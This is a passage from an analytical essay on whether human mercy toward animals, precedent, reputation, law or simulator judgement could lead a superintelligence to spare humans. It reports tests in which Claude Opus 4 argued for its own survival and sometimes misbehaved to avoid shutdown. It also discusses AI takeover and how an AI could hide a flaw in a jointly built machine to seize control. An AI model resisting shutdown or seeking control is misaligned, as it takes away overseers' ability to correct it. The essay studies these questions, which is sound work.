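Oesterheld argues that only sincere attempts to benefit others correlate with sincere attempts elsewhere. Someone who makes only a token gesture, such as giving up veal, should therefore expect a superintelligence to do, at best, about as much for humans.

### The record so far

Humans have already made most of these choices, usually against the animals. *Veganism as the Alignment Test for Longtermism* notes that people confine and kill tens of billions of animals a year in grim conditions, and asks how anyone can trust humanity's larger plans if it can't agree to stop. *Quick pig based intuition pump on superintelligence* uses pigs to show how intelligence and moral concern already relate when humans are the more intelligent side. In *Veganism is necessary*, the author would rather be killed by a machine whose only goal is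 making paperclips, since it would have no use for torture, than live under one that faithfully serves the people now in power.

For the person deciding what to do, humans' record with animals affects s but not h. If that record shows how the strong generally treat the weak, then 0.2 may be too high a value for s, but sparing animals from now on still adds h.

It is also unclear what the record is evidence of. Hoffman thinks that almost nobody wants chickens to suffer as they do, and that shoppers have no good way to tell whether paying more makes a difference. He blames poor coordination, which would not be a problem for a single superintelligence. One of his readers answered that plenty of people choose the cheaper meat even when they know about the farms. I think the reader is right about many shoppers, but the price matters too. A family's refusal to spend a few percent of its income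 on sparing animals is weak evidence of what a machine would do if it could spare humans for a billionth of its resources. A billionth of the world's annual income is about 100,000 dollars, and people already spend far more than that on wildlife, though much of the money goes to reserves for a few favoured species.

The grim reading also leaves out moral change. If a species farmed animals for thousands of years and then stopped, that would be evidence of where longer reflection leads, and a superintelligence can reflect for as long as it likes. *Veganism is necessary* accepts something close to this. It says there would be grounds for hope if there were a single community in which nobody exploited the powerless, and it was large enough that the rest of the world might copy it.

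The reasons for the change would matter, though. If people gave up farming animals out of pity, that would be little evidence of how a machine without pity would act. If they gave it up because meat grown in vats had become cheaper, they would have sacrificed nothing, whereas a machine that found humans even slightly inconvenient would have to sacrifice something to spare them.

### Animals in evidential cooperation

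Writers on evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) consider animals only indirectly, through cooperators who care about them. Finnveden's *Implications of ECL* states the principle that ECL recommends benefiting the values of people whose decisions might correlate with ours.

Oesterheld acknowledges that this matches morality poorly. It leaves out young children, nearly all animals and even strict causal decision theorists, yet he and most other people care about all of them. He also distinguishes caring about others from benefiting them for one's own ends. An egoist in sixteenth-century Spain would be wise to behave like a devout Catholic to avoid punishment, but she would stop once the punishments ended. Likewise, a person who spares hens only because of h would go back to eating them if she learned that h was zero.

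*Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* suggests that people might build the values of at least some animals into the future, for moral or cooperative reasons, much as they might include the values of people from every country. The post expresses uncertainty about how far to take this idea. The cooperative reason would require some partner other than the animals, since animals such as hens can't reciprocate.

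Recent criticism targets the correlation itself. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, doubts that the idea should guide humans or early AIs, and probably advanced superintelligences as well. He sketches a model in which agents correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* similarly argues that whatever correlates two agents' decisions has probably shaped their values too.

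If they are right, someone who spares animals out of concern for the weak gets evidence mainly about machines that share that concern, which would probably have spared humans anyway. Her choice gives her the least evidence about the machine she has reason to fear, whose only goal is making paperclips.

Hoffman rejects the inference from animals for a different reason. He holds that respect for other agents rests on reciprocal decision-making, which most animals can't take part in because they can't make or keep agreements. He told Kőrösi that the argument for mercy could work, at most, among agents who decide on explicitly decision-theoretic grounds. Expecting to instill the rule in higher-level agents seemed to him like wishful thinking. He thought it made more sense to ask which stronger agents, such as future civilizations or the overseers of a simulation, are likely to have influence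 over us, and what they care about.

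## Precedent: sparing the weak so that later and stronger minds do the same

Hoffman suggested asking which stronger agents are likely to have influence over us. For a superintelligence, the most likely candidates are machines built after it, perhaps by the superintelligence itself. If it destroys its makers, it shows those machines that a creation can get rid of its creator, when it may be the creator next time. Sparing its makers may help establish a custom that protects it once something stronger has taken its place.

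This argument from precedent does not need correlation between strangers, because the later machine sees what the earlier one did and responds to it. A causal decision theorist can therefore accept it.

### The pension game

Economists study the same structure in overlapping-generations games, where each player lives for a limited time that overlaps with the next player's. The simplest is Peter Hammond's "pension game" of 1975. People have an income when young and none when old, and they cannot save, so the old eat only if the young feed them. A young woman gets nothing back from the old man she feeds, but she may feed him anyway when the next generation will feed her only if she did.

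Rangel (2003), in *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods*, gives an exact condition for such a custom to last among selfish people. Let w be a person's wealth and g the gift that each generation makes to the one before. V is the value of the wealth a person keeps, and B is the value of what she receives in old age. The custom can last if and only if, for every generation,

V(w − g) + B(g) ≥ V(w) + B(0)

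Suppose people earn 10 when young and nothing when old, and their satisfaction in each half of life is the square root of what they consume. A person who keeps everything gets √10 + √0, or about 3.16. A person who gives away 5 when young and receives 5 when old gets √5 + √5, or about 4.47.

In Rangel's version, each generation supports the one before it if that generation did its duty, and gives it nothing otherwise. This refusal counts as doing its own duty. The punishment lasts one period and falls only on the offender. The threat is believable because the punishers keep what they would have given.

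Other economists extended the idea beyond pensions. In *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, Cremer (1986) argued that people with finite careers cooperate more inside an organization that will outlive them, and that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. In *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, Kandori (1992) proved that players can approximately sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if their lives and the periods they share are long enough. That condition may not hold for a machine whose successor overtakes it in an afternoon, because the two would share very little time.

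### The condition for an AI

In the AI version, humans are the old, the superintelligence is the young, and the machine that later surpasses it is the next generation. As before, c is the cost of sparing humans and b is the value of being spared. Let q be the chance that a stronger successor comes to exist, learns how the AI treated its makers, and treats the AI accordingly. Sparing humans then changes the AI's prospects by qb − c, so it pays when

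q × b > c

Successors that would spare or destroy the AI regardless of how it treated humans add nothing to q. Suppose there is an even chance of a stronger successor, a one-in-five chance that it learns what happened, and a one-in-a-hundred chance that it then responds in kind. Then q is 0.001. If preserving the Earth takes a billionth of the AI's resources, the top of Greenblatt's estimate, being spared must be worth more than a millionth of those resources to the AI for preservation to be worthwhile.

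The form of the AI's goals matters here too. If satisfaction rises with the square root of income, a young person who gives away half her income needs to be at least 41 percent sure of receiving the same amount in old age. If she gives away only a hundredth, 5 percent is enough, because even a small gift means a lot to someone who would otherwise have nothing. With linear goals, a unit received is worth no more than a unit given up, so the same exchange isn't worth making at any q below 1. But if growth makes the successor a thousand times richer than the AI, and the successor leaves the AI the same share that the AI left humans, q only has to exceed one in a thousand.

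### When someone knows they are last

If everyone knows that the tenth machine will be as strong as physics allows, the tenth has no successor to fear and does not spare the ninth. The ninth then has no reason to spare the eighth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier machine, so the first has no reason to spare humans. Cooperation fails in the same way on Oesterheld's donation ladder when everyone knows their rank. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* describes the repeated-game version, the chainstore paradox, in which a shop that faces a known number of rivals gains nothing from a reputation for fighting them.

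But the custom collapses only if a machine is almost certain that it will have no successor to answer to. If c is a billionth and b is a thousandth, each machine has reason to comply as long as its q stays above one in a million. The custom might not survive a mature science that lets machines prove how close they are to the limits.

### What a successor can see

The pension custom also depends on good memory. Bhaskar (1994), in *Sustaining Inter-Generational Altruism When Social Memory Is Bounded*, showed that it breaks down when each person can observe only a limited number of predecessors. Suppose a machine can see what the last five machines did. Its successor will see what it and the latest four of those did, but not what the oldest did. The successor's response therefore can't depend on the oldest machine's conduct, so our machine has no reason to let that conduct affect its choice.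 Every machine in the line ignores the oldest conduct it can see, for the same reason. The second oldest then can't matter either, and so on, until no past conduct affects any machine's choice.

Players can sustain the transfers by randomizing in the right proportions, but Bhaskar found that these arrangements fail once players' preferences vary slightly and unpredictably. Bhaskar (1998), in *Informational Constraints and the Overlapping Generations Model*, reached much the same conclusion for other mild limits on what people know.

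Digital records might give machines better memories than people have. Bhaskar suggested that money could make up for limited memory, and living humans could do something similar, since their survival would show that no machine had yet destroyed them. Once humans were gone, a later machine might not be able to tell which predecessor had destroyed them, and the machine that did it would have had the best opportunity to alter the records.

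### Two rules of reputation

An AI may care about the opinions of many agents besides its direct successors. The theory of indirect reciprocity describes how such opinions sustain cooperation. In its standard model, members of a large population meet in pairs, and one of them, the donor, can give up c so that the other gains b. The two may never meet again, so any reward has to come from others who learned what the donor did. These observers resemble Soares's punishers, except that they react to conduct they have observed instead of conduct they predict.

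How observers judge a refusal to help makes a large difference. Under image scoring, which the biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund proposed in 1998, a donor's reputation improves whenever it helps and worsens whenever it refuses. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* contrasts this with standing, a rule the economist Robert Sugden had proposed earlier. Under standing, everyone begins in good standing and loses it by refusing to help someone else in good standing. Refusing someone who has lost good standing does not damage the refuser's own.

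*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* (Schmid, Shati and colleagues, 2021) describes a flaw in scoring. Donors are supposed to turn away people with bad reputations, but doing so damages their own reputations, so a self-interested donor will stop punishing anyone. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa looked for rules without this problem by searching every combination of a simple rule for judging and a simple rule for acting. *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct* (2026) reports that only eight of the 4,096 combinations were stable and kept cooperation high. These "leading eight" include standing but not scoring.

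The condition for cooperation resembles the one for pensions. In *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (2025), Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase show that helping is worthwhile when the improvement in one's chance of a good reputation, multiplied by the long-run value of that reputation, exceeds the helper's loss, c. For the simpler rules, that value equals the recipient's gain, b. If observers misjudge a fraction μ of acts, the condition becomes (1 − 2μ)b > c, so with one error in ten, b must exceed 1.25c. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) finds that when everyone can see reputations, all eight rules can last if the weight agents put on the future exceeds c/b.

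Suppose a superintelligence is deciding whether to destroy humans in front of other AIs whose good opinion it needs. It would gain 1 by taking the Earth and lose 3 from a bad reputation. Under the scoring rule, it would lose the 3 for destroying humans no matter what they had done to animals, so it spares humans. Under the standing rule, the other AIs consider whether humans are in good standing. A hen has never refused help to anyone, so she keeps the good standing that everyone starts with, and people who killed her when they had other things to eat have lost theirs. The superintelligence can therefore destroy those people and gain 1 without losing anything.

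| Rule | AI destroys humans who spared animals | AI destroys humans who did not | AI spares humans who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Loses reputation | Loses reputation | Keeps reputation |
| Standing | Loses reputation | Keeps reputation | Keeps reputation |
| Stern judging | Loses reputation | Keeps reputation | Loses reputation |

Stern judging, another of the leading eight, is worse for humans, because a donor loses its good reputation by helping someone with a bad one. Four of the eight have this feature. So does the punishment strategy in Rangel's pension game, which is stern judging applied to a single line of descent. Under that strategy, a machine that spared humans despite their bad record would lose its own claim to protection.

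Humans might reply that hens don't count because they can't give or refuse help. If the other AIs agreed, factory farms would not hurt humans' reputation. But a superintelligence could then argue that humans don't count for the same reason, since they can't give it anything it needs.

Under all eight rules in the model, a donor with a bad reputation can regain a good one through a single act of helping someone in good standing. If humans stopped farming animals, and the audience counted the treatment of animals, destroying humans would again damage an AI's reputation. Kindness to animals would then help protect humans causally, without requiring shared decision procedures. It is doubtful that a real audience would forgive thousands of years of farming so quickly.

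Real observers also disagree. In simulations by Schmid and colleagues, players misread 5 percent of the acts they saw, and each kept a private list of reputations. Players who followed the standing rule came to regard one another as bad 11.6 percent of the time, because the first mistakes led to further disagreements about which refusals were justified. The evidence is mixed on whether people excuse justified refusals at all, according to Glynatsi and colleagues, and nobody knows which rule a society of AIs would adopt.

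### Law among AIs

A shared legal system would replace these private opinions with a public judgement. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this in *Prefer law to values* (2009), a post on his blog *Overcoming Bias*. He compared living among capable robots to choosing a country to move to. A sensible emigrant cares less about the inhabitants' stated values than about whether they trade and keep the peace. Once robots are vastly more capable than people, the choice is more like picking a country to retire in, since retirees have few skills to sell and mostly need their neighbours to respect their property. Hanson thinks humans could live comfortably on their savings if the robots use the same law with humans as among themselves.

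He saw one danger in his comparison, since newcomers to a democracy might vote to overturn the law. He also remarked that people don't much like wild animals, which neither obey laws nor make good partners. This is awkward for his case because a superintelligence might think the same of us.

In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace gives a reason why robots without sympathy might leave the law intact. Suppose five blocs have equal power and property worth 100 each. If four of them rob the fifth and share the proceeds, each has 125. But this shows that a majority can rob a minority, and three of them could then turn on the fourth. A bloc that sees more than a one-in-five chance of being the next victim and losing everything does better by leaving the fifth alone. Grace also points out that plotters need to recruit a majority before anyone reports them, which is difficult for any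 kind of agent.

The argument looks stronger when the victims own little. If robbing humans would make the AIs only a billionth richer, even a one-in-a-billion chance of being robbed next should deter them. However, Grace thinks that precedent loses its force where society has an obvious dividing line. The robbers could treat humans as a special case, and nobody would then have reason to expect another robbery. She therefore hopes for a wide range of robots and human-robot mixtures, and warns against giving humans and machines separate laws. A reader of Hanson's later post *Retiring Humans* likewise objected that robots would have a clear characteristic to organize around.

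In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi illustrates the argument with Alaska, whose residents' property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, take it all and win any war that followed. He thinks they refrain mainly because total confiscation would frighten every other owner and wreck the economy. AIs that own property would have the same fear if human property were confiscated, even if humans no longer did any useful work.

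When Assadi defended this on the podcast AXRP, in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the host, Daniel Filan, suggested that AIs could instead take property from everyone who is useless and keep protecting everyone who works. Assadi answered with three grades of AI. The weakest still do some useful work after humans have stopped, but one day they will be obsolete too, and they would regret having helped to establish that the obsolete lose everything. Filan noted that this assumes AI progress continues. He also thought that engineers might keep upgrading old AIs to stay useful, since they can inspect and change an AI far more easily than a brain. Assadi asked why humans could not be upgraded too, perhaps as digital copies. If upgrading works much better for machines, then only humans become obsolete, and the weaker AIs have no reason to fear a rule that takes property from the obsolete.

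The strong have sometimes ignored laws that protect the weak. The Cherokees had treaties with the United States and had taken up modern farming, as Jefferson's policy encouraged, but Andrew Jackson's government removed them to Oklahoma anyway. Assadi argues that this was a mistake even from a selfish point of view, because other tribes stopped trusting American offers and the wars that followed were expensive. That supports his claim that precedents have consequences for those who set them, but the removal also shows that a strong party may ignore those consequences. He concedes that the destruction of the Tasmanians in the nineteenth century probably did benefit the settlers. The settlers shared no legal system with them and found no authorities to bargain with.

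In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans would not be safe even if AIs needed property rights among themselves. Nobody who sees a farmer collect his hen's eggs concludes that he is a thief and refuses to do business with him. AIs could likewise respect one another's property while taking everything from humans. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give mice most of the property and all the big decisions. They would expect the human residents to hold nearly all the power before long, regardless of the original laws.

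Onlookers can imagine themselves in the Alaskan's place but not the hen's, since a farmer's neighbours will never be hens. An AI that expects a stronger one to replace it could end up in the position humans are in now, so Assadi's argument has some force while there are many AIs and their relative power keeps changing. He accepts that it has none if one AI overtakes everyone else at once, because nobody would be left to draw the lesson. He puts the chance of an explosion in AI software, the usual route to such dominance, at 5 to 10 percent.

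### Promises to present AI systems

Humans are still the stronger party in their dealings with AI, so they can set precedents of their own. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, the AI company Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers, produced by training, that determine how a model behaves, so keeping them lets the company run the model again. Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record its preferences about future models, but did not promise to act on them. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement and asked for more support for users who had become attached to it.

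Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies, wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the promise to preserve model weights went beyond anything he had seen from other labs.

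Anthropic's reasons included safety. In fictional tests, its model Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, and sometimes misbehaved if the test left it no other way to avoid shutdown. A model that expects preservation may have less reason to resist. That benefit comes while humans can still switch models off, and doesn't depend on a superintelligence honouring the precedent later.

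Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights has two weaknesses as a precedent. First, a stored model is neither running nor free, so a superintelligence that repaid humans in kind could scan their brains and archive the scans. Second, Anthropic keeps the weights however the model behaves, so preservation does not reward good conduct. Rangel finds that guaranteeing the old a minimum level of support reduces what selfish generations will voluntarily do for each other, because a generation that fails to cooperate then has less to lose.

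Rangel's model also shows that selfish people need something in return for a gift to a later generation, such as clean air or fair treatment of future AIs. They will make the gift only if they depend on later generations for support and those generations support only people who made it. Humans meet the first condition, since they will depend on AIs in their retirement, but they have no way to make AIs base that support on how people treated earlier models.

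Trade may be a better place to start. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that humans and AIs are by default in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does best by disabling the other. They propose letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, so that many small exchanges replace a single confrontation. They expect little from a bare right not to suffer needless harm, which is roughly what the law now gives some animals. Assadi notes that their plan assumes AIs will want to hire humans. If they stopped wanting to, any protection would have to come from custom.

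### Successors that an AI designs for itself

Humans worry about their successors because they don't know how to give them reliable goals, but a superintelligence might. If it wants paperclips and can build a stronger machine that also wants paperclips, it doesn't need a custom of sparing the weak to restrain that machine. It may not even mind if the new machine destroys it to make more paperclips. Claude Opus 4 showed a milder form of this preference in Anthropic's tests, where it objected most to replacement by a model that did not share its values.

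An AI can't, however, choose the goals of a rival that someone else builds. Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could deal with this by inspecting each other's minds, or by jointly building a third AI that serves both. Assadi doubts these methods would remove every problem, because neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and one party could hide a flaw in the joint machine and use it to take control later. An AI with those worries would still have some use for a reputation, though mainly among other AIs.

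Precedent matters most to a machine that is strong enough to destroy humans but cannot yet control its successor. An unaligned successor would respect the custom of sparing the weak only out of fear of the machine after it, so the custom depends on a long line of machines that each fail to align the next. The first machine to succeed has no successor to fear. Unless it needs to impress rivals, it gains nothing by keeping the custom, like the last generation in the pension game, and every earlier machine that foresees this has less reason to spare anyone.

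## The argument that simulators may be judging how humans treat the weak

A machine with no rivals and no successor to fear could still be running on someone else's computer. Near the end of his 2003 paper on the simulation argument, Bostrom suggested that this possibility gives every civilization a selfish reason to behave well. Simulators resemble gods, he wrote, because they made the world, can watch everything in it and can break its laws. But simulators may themselves live in a simulation, and then someone more powerful can punish them. The argument has five steps:

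1. No civilization can be sure that it is in base reality.
2. Simulators can watch the beings they simulate and reward or punish them, perhaps in an afterlife.
3. Some simulators may do this by moral criteria.
4. Every civilization, including the one in base reality, therefore has a selfish reason to meet those criteria.
5. This reason applies to simulators too, which makes them likelier to act morally and so strengthens everyone else's reason.

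Bostrom called the last step a "truly virtuous circle" and thought it might produce a universal ethical imperative that it would be in everyone's interest to obey. The argument needs no correlation between distant minds, because the simulators see what someone does and respond to it. Even a causal decision theorist can therefore accept the argument.

The passage does not specify which morality the simulators enforce. Bostrom (2025) says in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that they might reward people according to familiar moral or religious norms. He finds this a little more credible because the simulators might be descended from humans who held those norms. Descendants who kept those norms might also have kept the common view that eating chickens is fine, so they might not reward people for treating animals better.

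Step 5 also has a gap, because ethical simulators might not judge anyone. They might give every creature a happy afterlife, including the cruel ones. That would give nobody a reason to be merciful, because the reward would not depend on mercy. The circle works only if the simulators think good conduct should be rewarded.

### Claims that mercy is what the simulators are testing

*Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* makes the stronger claim that the world may exist to test how the strong treat the weak. It describes simulators who convince a being that it has absolute power, if necessary by editing its mind so that its false beliefs seem provable. In one example, a group of old women have mastered wizardry and rule their world. After a few years the simulators take them out of the simulation and tell them that magic isn't real. Those who were merciful to the weak receive resources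 in the outer world, while the rest become ordinary citizens there. The post ends with a request that readers be kind to unfortunate people, weaker countries and weaker animals, in case they are being tested too.

The test assumes that people show their character most clearly in how they treat the helpless. A shopkeeper who is honest with customers may only want them to come back, but a hen can't return a favour or take revenge. The novelist Milan Kundera wrote in 1984 that humanity's real moral test is how it treats the animals at its mercy, and that it has failed completely. But the results would be hard to interpret. Many people who eat hens would never exploit a helpless child, because they think that children matter and hens don't. Their treatment of hens shows which beings they think matter, but it shows less about how they treat those beings.

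The post argues that humans would run such tests because they value divine justice for its own sake. A reader objected that a powerful civilization that had already made its own AI safe would have no reason to run them. The author replied that any group that fears total defeat might run tests to make its enemies wonder whether they are in one.

Paul Christiano offered a more practical motive in a 2018 thought experiment. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor*, a later post written partly with GPT-4, reconstructs it as follows. Humans simulate evolution repeatedly until it produces a civilization slightly less advanced than their own. They check whether this civilization is "nice" and, if it is, hand over control of the real world to it. Being nice includes being willing to do the same for a civilization it simulates. Humans may themselves be living in someone else's version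 of this experiment. If so, how they treat the beings they simulate could decide whether their own simulators let them out.

Simulators like these would have a strong interest in the answer, because they would be choosing their own successors. But they would mainly want to know how humans treat the minds they create, and the closest example on Earth is how humans treat AI systems. The treatment of animals would be only indirect evidence. It might still matter a good deal, because the post suggests saving computing power by stopping each simulation before its inhabitants can simulate anyone. Simulators who did that would have little evidence except how the inhabitants treated animals and early AIs.

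Other writers think the AI is the one being tested. *Message to Any Future AI* tells a future AI that it is probably in a simulation, with an unknown number of levels, that tests its benevolence. *Alignment by default* argues that a superintelligence should take seriously the chance that someone is testing whether it will spare its creators. On this view, how humans treat animals isn't part of the test.

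### Simulations run for entertainment or research

Robin Hanson drew very different advice from the same suspicion in *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001). He argued that people who might be living in a simulation should live more for today, care less about others, be entertaining, get involved in pivotal events and keep any famous people nearby happy. He expected that perhaps the vast majority of historical simulations would be run for their value as stories.

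Hanson illustrated this with a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium, made so that one person from the future can attend. The simulation lasts one night and includes only the building and whoever is visible from it. A simulated guest who knew this would want the visitor to have a good time, since the world might end if the visitor got bored. The guest would have little reason to save for retirement or help the poor in Ethiopia, because neither the guest's retirement nor Ethiopia would be simulated.

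This reasoning weakens the case for kindness to animals. Hanson expected simulators to save effort by filling in distant people with simple programs or old recordings. Hens in closed sheds, which almost nobody visits, would be obvious candidates for the same shortcut. A person who took the idea seriously might conclude that most farm animals feel nothing because nobody is simulating them in detail. Hanson did allow that some simulators might enjoy playing a moral God, in which case it would be wise to live in ways they find praiseworthy.

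Hal Finney, a programmer who read an early draft of Hanson's paper, objected that its advice depends heavily on what the simulators want (exchange in Hanson's *Re: How To Live In A Simulation*, 2001). He counted 21 uses of "if" in the draft. Bostrom thinks Hanson's points may be sound but are weak, and that other considerations partly outweigh them.

Finney's objection applies equally to the moral version, since many simulators might have no interest in judging anyone. Sentience Institute's *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* describes simulations as promising tools for research on catastrophes and on how values change. *Our Reality*, a forum post, presents a scenario in which a paperclip maximizer runs our world to learn about the kinds of AI that civilizations build. Simulators doing such research would want to see what people do without interference, so they would have no reason to reward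 anyone during the run. They could reward people afterwards, but would need a further motive.

| Purpose of the simulation | Human's reason to spare animals | Superintelligence's reason to spare humans |
|---|---|---|
| To judge how the strong treat the weak | Strong, if the simulators think animals count | Strong, if they think humans count |
| To choose a civilization to release | Indirect, as evidence of how humans would treat minds they create | Slight, unless the simulators might release the machine too |
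| To test an AI before relying on it | None | Possibly strong |
| To study history | None | None |
| To entertain | Depends on the audience | Depends on the audience |

These other purposes reduce the chance of a reward but don't remove it. Bostrom divides his credence evenly among his three propositions, which puts the chance that we are simulated at about one in three. If simulators judge the inhabitants by their mercy in one simulation in a thousand, the chance that we are in such a simulation is about 1 in 3,000. A reward worth more than 3,000 times the sacrifice would still justify the sacrifice, provided that no simulators reward the opposite.

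### The many-gods objection

That proviso comes from an objection to Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century wager. Pascal argued that believers in God give up little and might gain infinite happiness, so a prudent person should bet on God. Denis Diderot replied that an imam could reason the same way. If one possible god rewards Christians and another punishes them, a person cannot tell from the wager alone which god to obey.

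Simulators are easier to compare than gods. Infinite rewards make every bet look equally good, because any chance of an infinite prize, however small, has infinite expected value. Bostrom notes that simulators obey the laws of nature at their own level and may well be finite. Their rewards would then be finite too, and the odds would matter. Let j be the chance that one's simulators reward sparing the weak, and a the chance that they give an equal reward for not sparing them. With b as the value of the reward and c as the cost of sparing, mercy pays when

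(j − a) × b > c

Suppose j is 1/3,000 and a is 1/4,000. The difference is 1/12,000, so the reward has to be worth more than 12,000 times the sacrifice. If a equals j, no reward is large enough, and if a is larger than j, the simulators give the strong a reason to be merciless.

It is hard to see why anyone would create a world to reward cruelty to hens, which suggests that j is larger than a. But simulators could reward cruelty incidentally. For example, they might reward fast economic growth, including the production of cheap meat. Hanson's list of things that might keep an audience interested includes violence.

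Confidence that j is larger depends on how much the simulators resemble humans. Evolved beings that needed cooperation to build a civilization probably have some regard for mercy. In the comments on *Karma Tests*, Matolcsi pointed out that beings in worlds with a different logic might not have evolved at all, so nobody can say what fraction of them enjoys torture. If the simulators are that strange, there is little reason to think either chance is larger. Simulators descended from humans are easier to predict, but they are also the most likely to share human attitudes to meat.

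### Whether suspicion spoils the test

People who suspect a test may behave well only to pass it. Suppose that half of all civilizations are kind, and that nine in ten kind civilizations spare their animals, while one in ten unkind ones do. A civilization that spares its animals is then 90 percent likely to be kind. Now suppose that half of the unkind civilizations that would have killed their animals spare them because they suspect a test. Then 55 percent of unkind civilizations spare their animals, and a civilization that does so is only 62 percent likely to be kind. *Philosophical Cyborg* similarly warns that a simulated civilization might pretend to be nice to get control.

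Some simulators might shut the world down if its people learned the truth. Hanson replies to Mark Walker, another reader of his draft, who argues that if the experimenters want unaware subjects, people should act as though they aren't simulated. Bostrom's *FAQ* describes a similar argument by the philosopher Preston Greene. If an experiment proved that our world is a simulation, our history would stop resembling that of unsimulated civilizations, and simulators who wanted to study such civilizations might lose interest. Bostrom thinks it is safe to suspect on philosophical grounds that we are simulated, because unsimulated people would have the same thoughts. Hanson thought too little suspicion might also be a problem, if many people in the simulators' own past had suspected they were simulated.

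An examiner could also discount good behaviour that began after people started writing about simulators. Earlier conduct would be better evidence, but it wouldn't show how people behave when they think nobody is watching, because for much of history most people believed in gods or spirits who could punish them. They still farmed animals, usually believing that the gods allowed it. Belief in a judge doesn't protect animals unless people also believe that the judge cares about animals.

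Simulators might be able to read motives directly instead of inferring them from behaviour. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a posthuman simulator could keep track of the beliefs in every human brain. A simulator that wanted to reward good character could then tell kindness from fear, and might give nothing to a being that was merciful only to pass the test. A superintelligence with no affection for humans could expect a reward only from simulators that reward good conduct whatever the motive.

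### An agent that is sure it is in base reality

Oesterheld's donation ladder fails when everyone knows their place on it, and Bostrom's circle could fail in the same way. People who know they are in base reality have no selfish reason to reward mercy in the worlds they simulate. People one level down who know their place then have no selfish reason to do so either, and the same follows at each level below.

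But a civilization would find it very hard to know its level, because simulators can fake almost any evidence. It may be certain that it is in base reality and be wrong. It would then drop out of the circle, but others would still have a reason to stay in as long as they couldn't tell whether their own simulators had dropped out. If half of all simulators dropped out, the chance of a reward would halve.

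The circle also has to start somewhere. Suppose that simulators regard rewarding mercy as good conduct, and reward other simulators who do it. Let s be a simulator's credence that it is itself simulated, π the share of simulators that reward mercy, B the value of being rewarded, and k the cost of rewarding others. A selfish simulator joins in when

s × π × B > k

If π is zero, nobody has a reason to join, however uncertain they are about their level. The imperative therefore requires at least a few simulators who reward mercy because they care about it, although Bostrom wrote that it would arise "from nowhere". If s is one third and one simulator in a thousand is of this kind, the others have a reason to join when B is more than 3,000 times k. As they join, π rises and the reason grows stronger.

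Bostrom's later remarks in the *FAQ* raise a further difficulty. He says that simulators could stop simulated civilizations from using too much computing power, so that most of them never run genuine simulations of their own. Suppose that a civilization in base reality runs a million simulations, and that only one simulated civilization in ten million gets to run its own. There is then an average of 0.1 simulated civilizations running simulations for each one in base reality that does. A civilization that finds itself running simulations could be 91 percent confident that it is in base reality. This weakens the circle where it matters most, because only civilizations that run simulations can reward anyone inside them. But if one simulated civilization in a thousand gets to run its own, the figure falls to about 0.1 percent.

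### What follows for humans

Bostrom advises people who might be simulated to live much as they would otherwise, which includes brushing their teeth, getting enough sleep and being kind to other people and to animals. Matolcsi tentatively agrees. His only guess is that the simulators value ordinary morality, including the Golden Rule. He also suggests being especially nice to young AIs, because their descendants may be the simulators and might care about these earlier AIs. He already thinks that people have obligations to the AIs they create, so this changes little for him. He finds it slightly suspicious that the existence of such gods should make no practical difference, and he sometimes tries to pray in case they answer, though he doesn't expect it to work.

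Matolcsi also considers an argument that he calls the exact inverse of Pascal's wager. It holds that humans are probably simulated but should act as though they were in base reality, because the stakes are higher there. Humans in base reality could eventually control the whole reachable universe, while simulated humans can hope for little more than the computer they run on and perhaps a few planets. Matolcsi doubts this argument because the simulators' universe may be so much larger than ours that a tiny share of it would be worth more than all of ours.

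The possibility that simulators are testing us gives people little new reason to treat animals well. People who think a hen's suffering matters already have a reason to spare her, and the argument won't persuade those who think it doesn't unless they have grounds to expect the simulators to disagree with them. The argument does have one advantage over the hope that human and machine choices are correlated, because a simulator could judge each person separately rather than as one of eight billion. That advantage would disappear if the simulators judged whole civilizations.

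Any reward would come from the simulators, so human kindness to hens would give a superintelligence no reason to spare humans. The simulators would have to step in to protect humans who had passed the test. Matolcsi mentions that friendly simulators could rescue humanity even if everything went wrong, but he doubts that humans can do anything to make this more likely. He adds that if we live in the kind of simulation he wants humans to build one day, the simulators are testing the AI, and it's unclear whether they expect anything from us.

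### What follows for a superintelligence

Sparing humans might take a very small share of a superintelligence's resources. *Alignment by default* starts from Yudkowsky's estimate that leaving the Earth its sunlight would use up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the machine's income, and argues that the machine should put the chance of being tested for mercy, j, much higher than that. If j is 1/3,000 and the reward is worth as much as the machine's whole income, the expected reward is about 740,000 times what the machine gives up, as long as no simulators reward the opposite. *how i learned to stop worrying and love the shoggoth* turns this into a version of Pascal's wager for machines, which asks what an AI would lose by behaving well if it turned out not to be simulated. The post also acknowledges that one of the possible gods might punish cruel believers.

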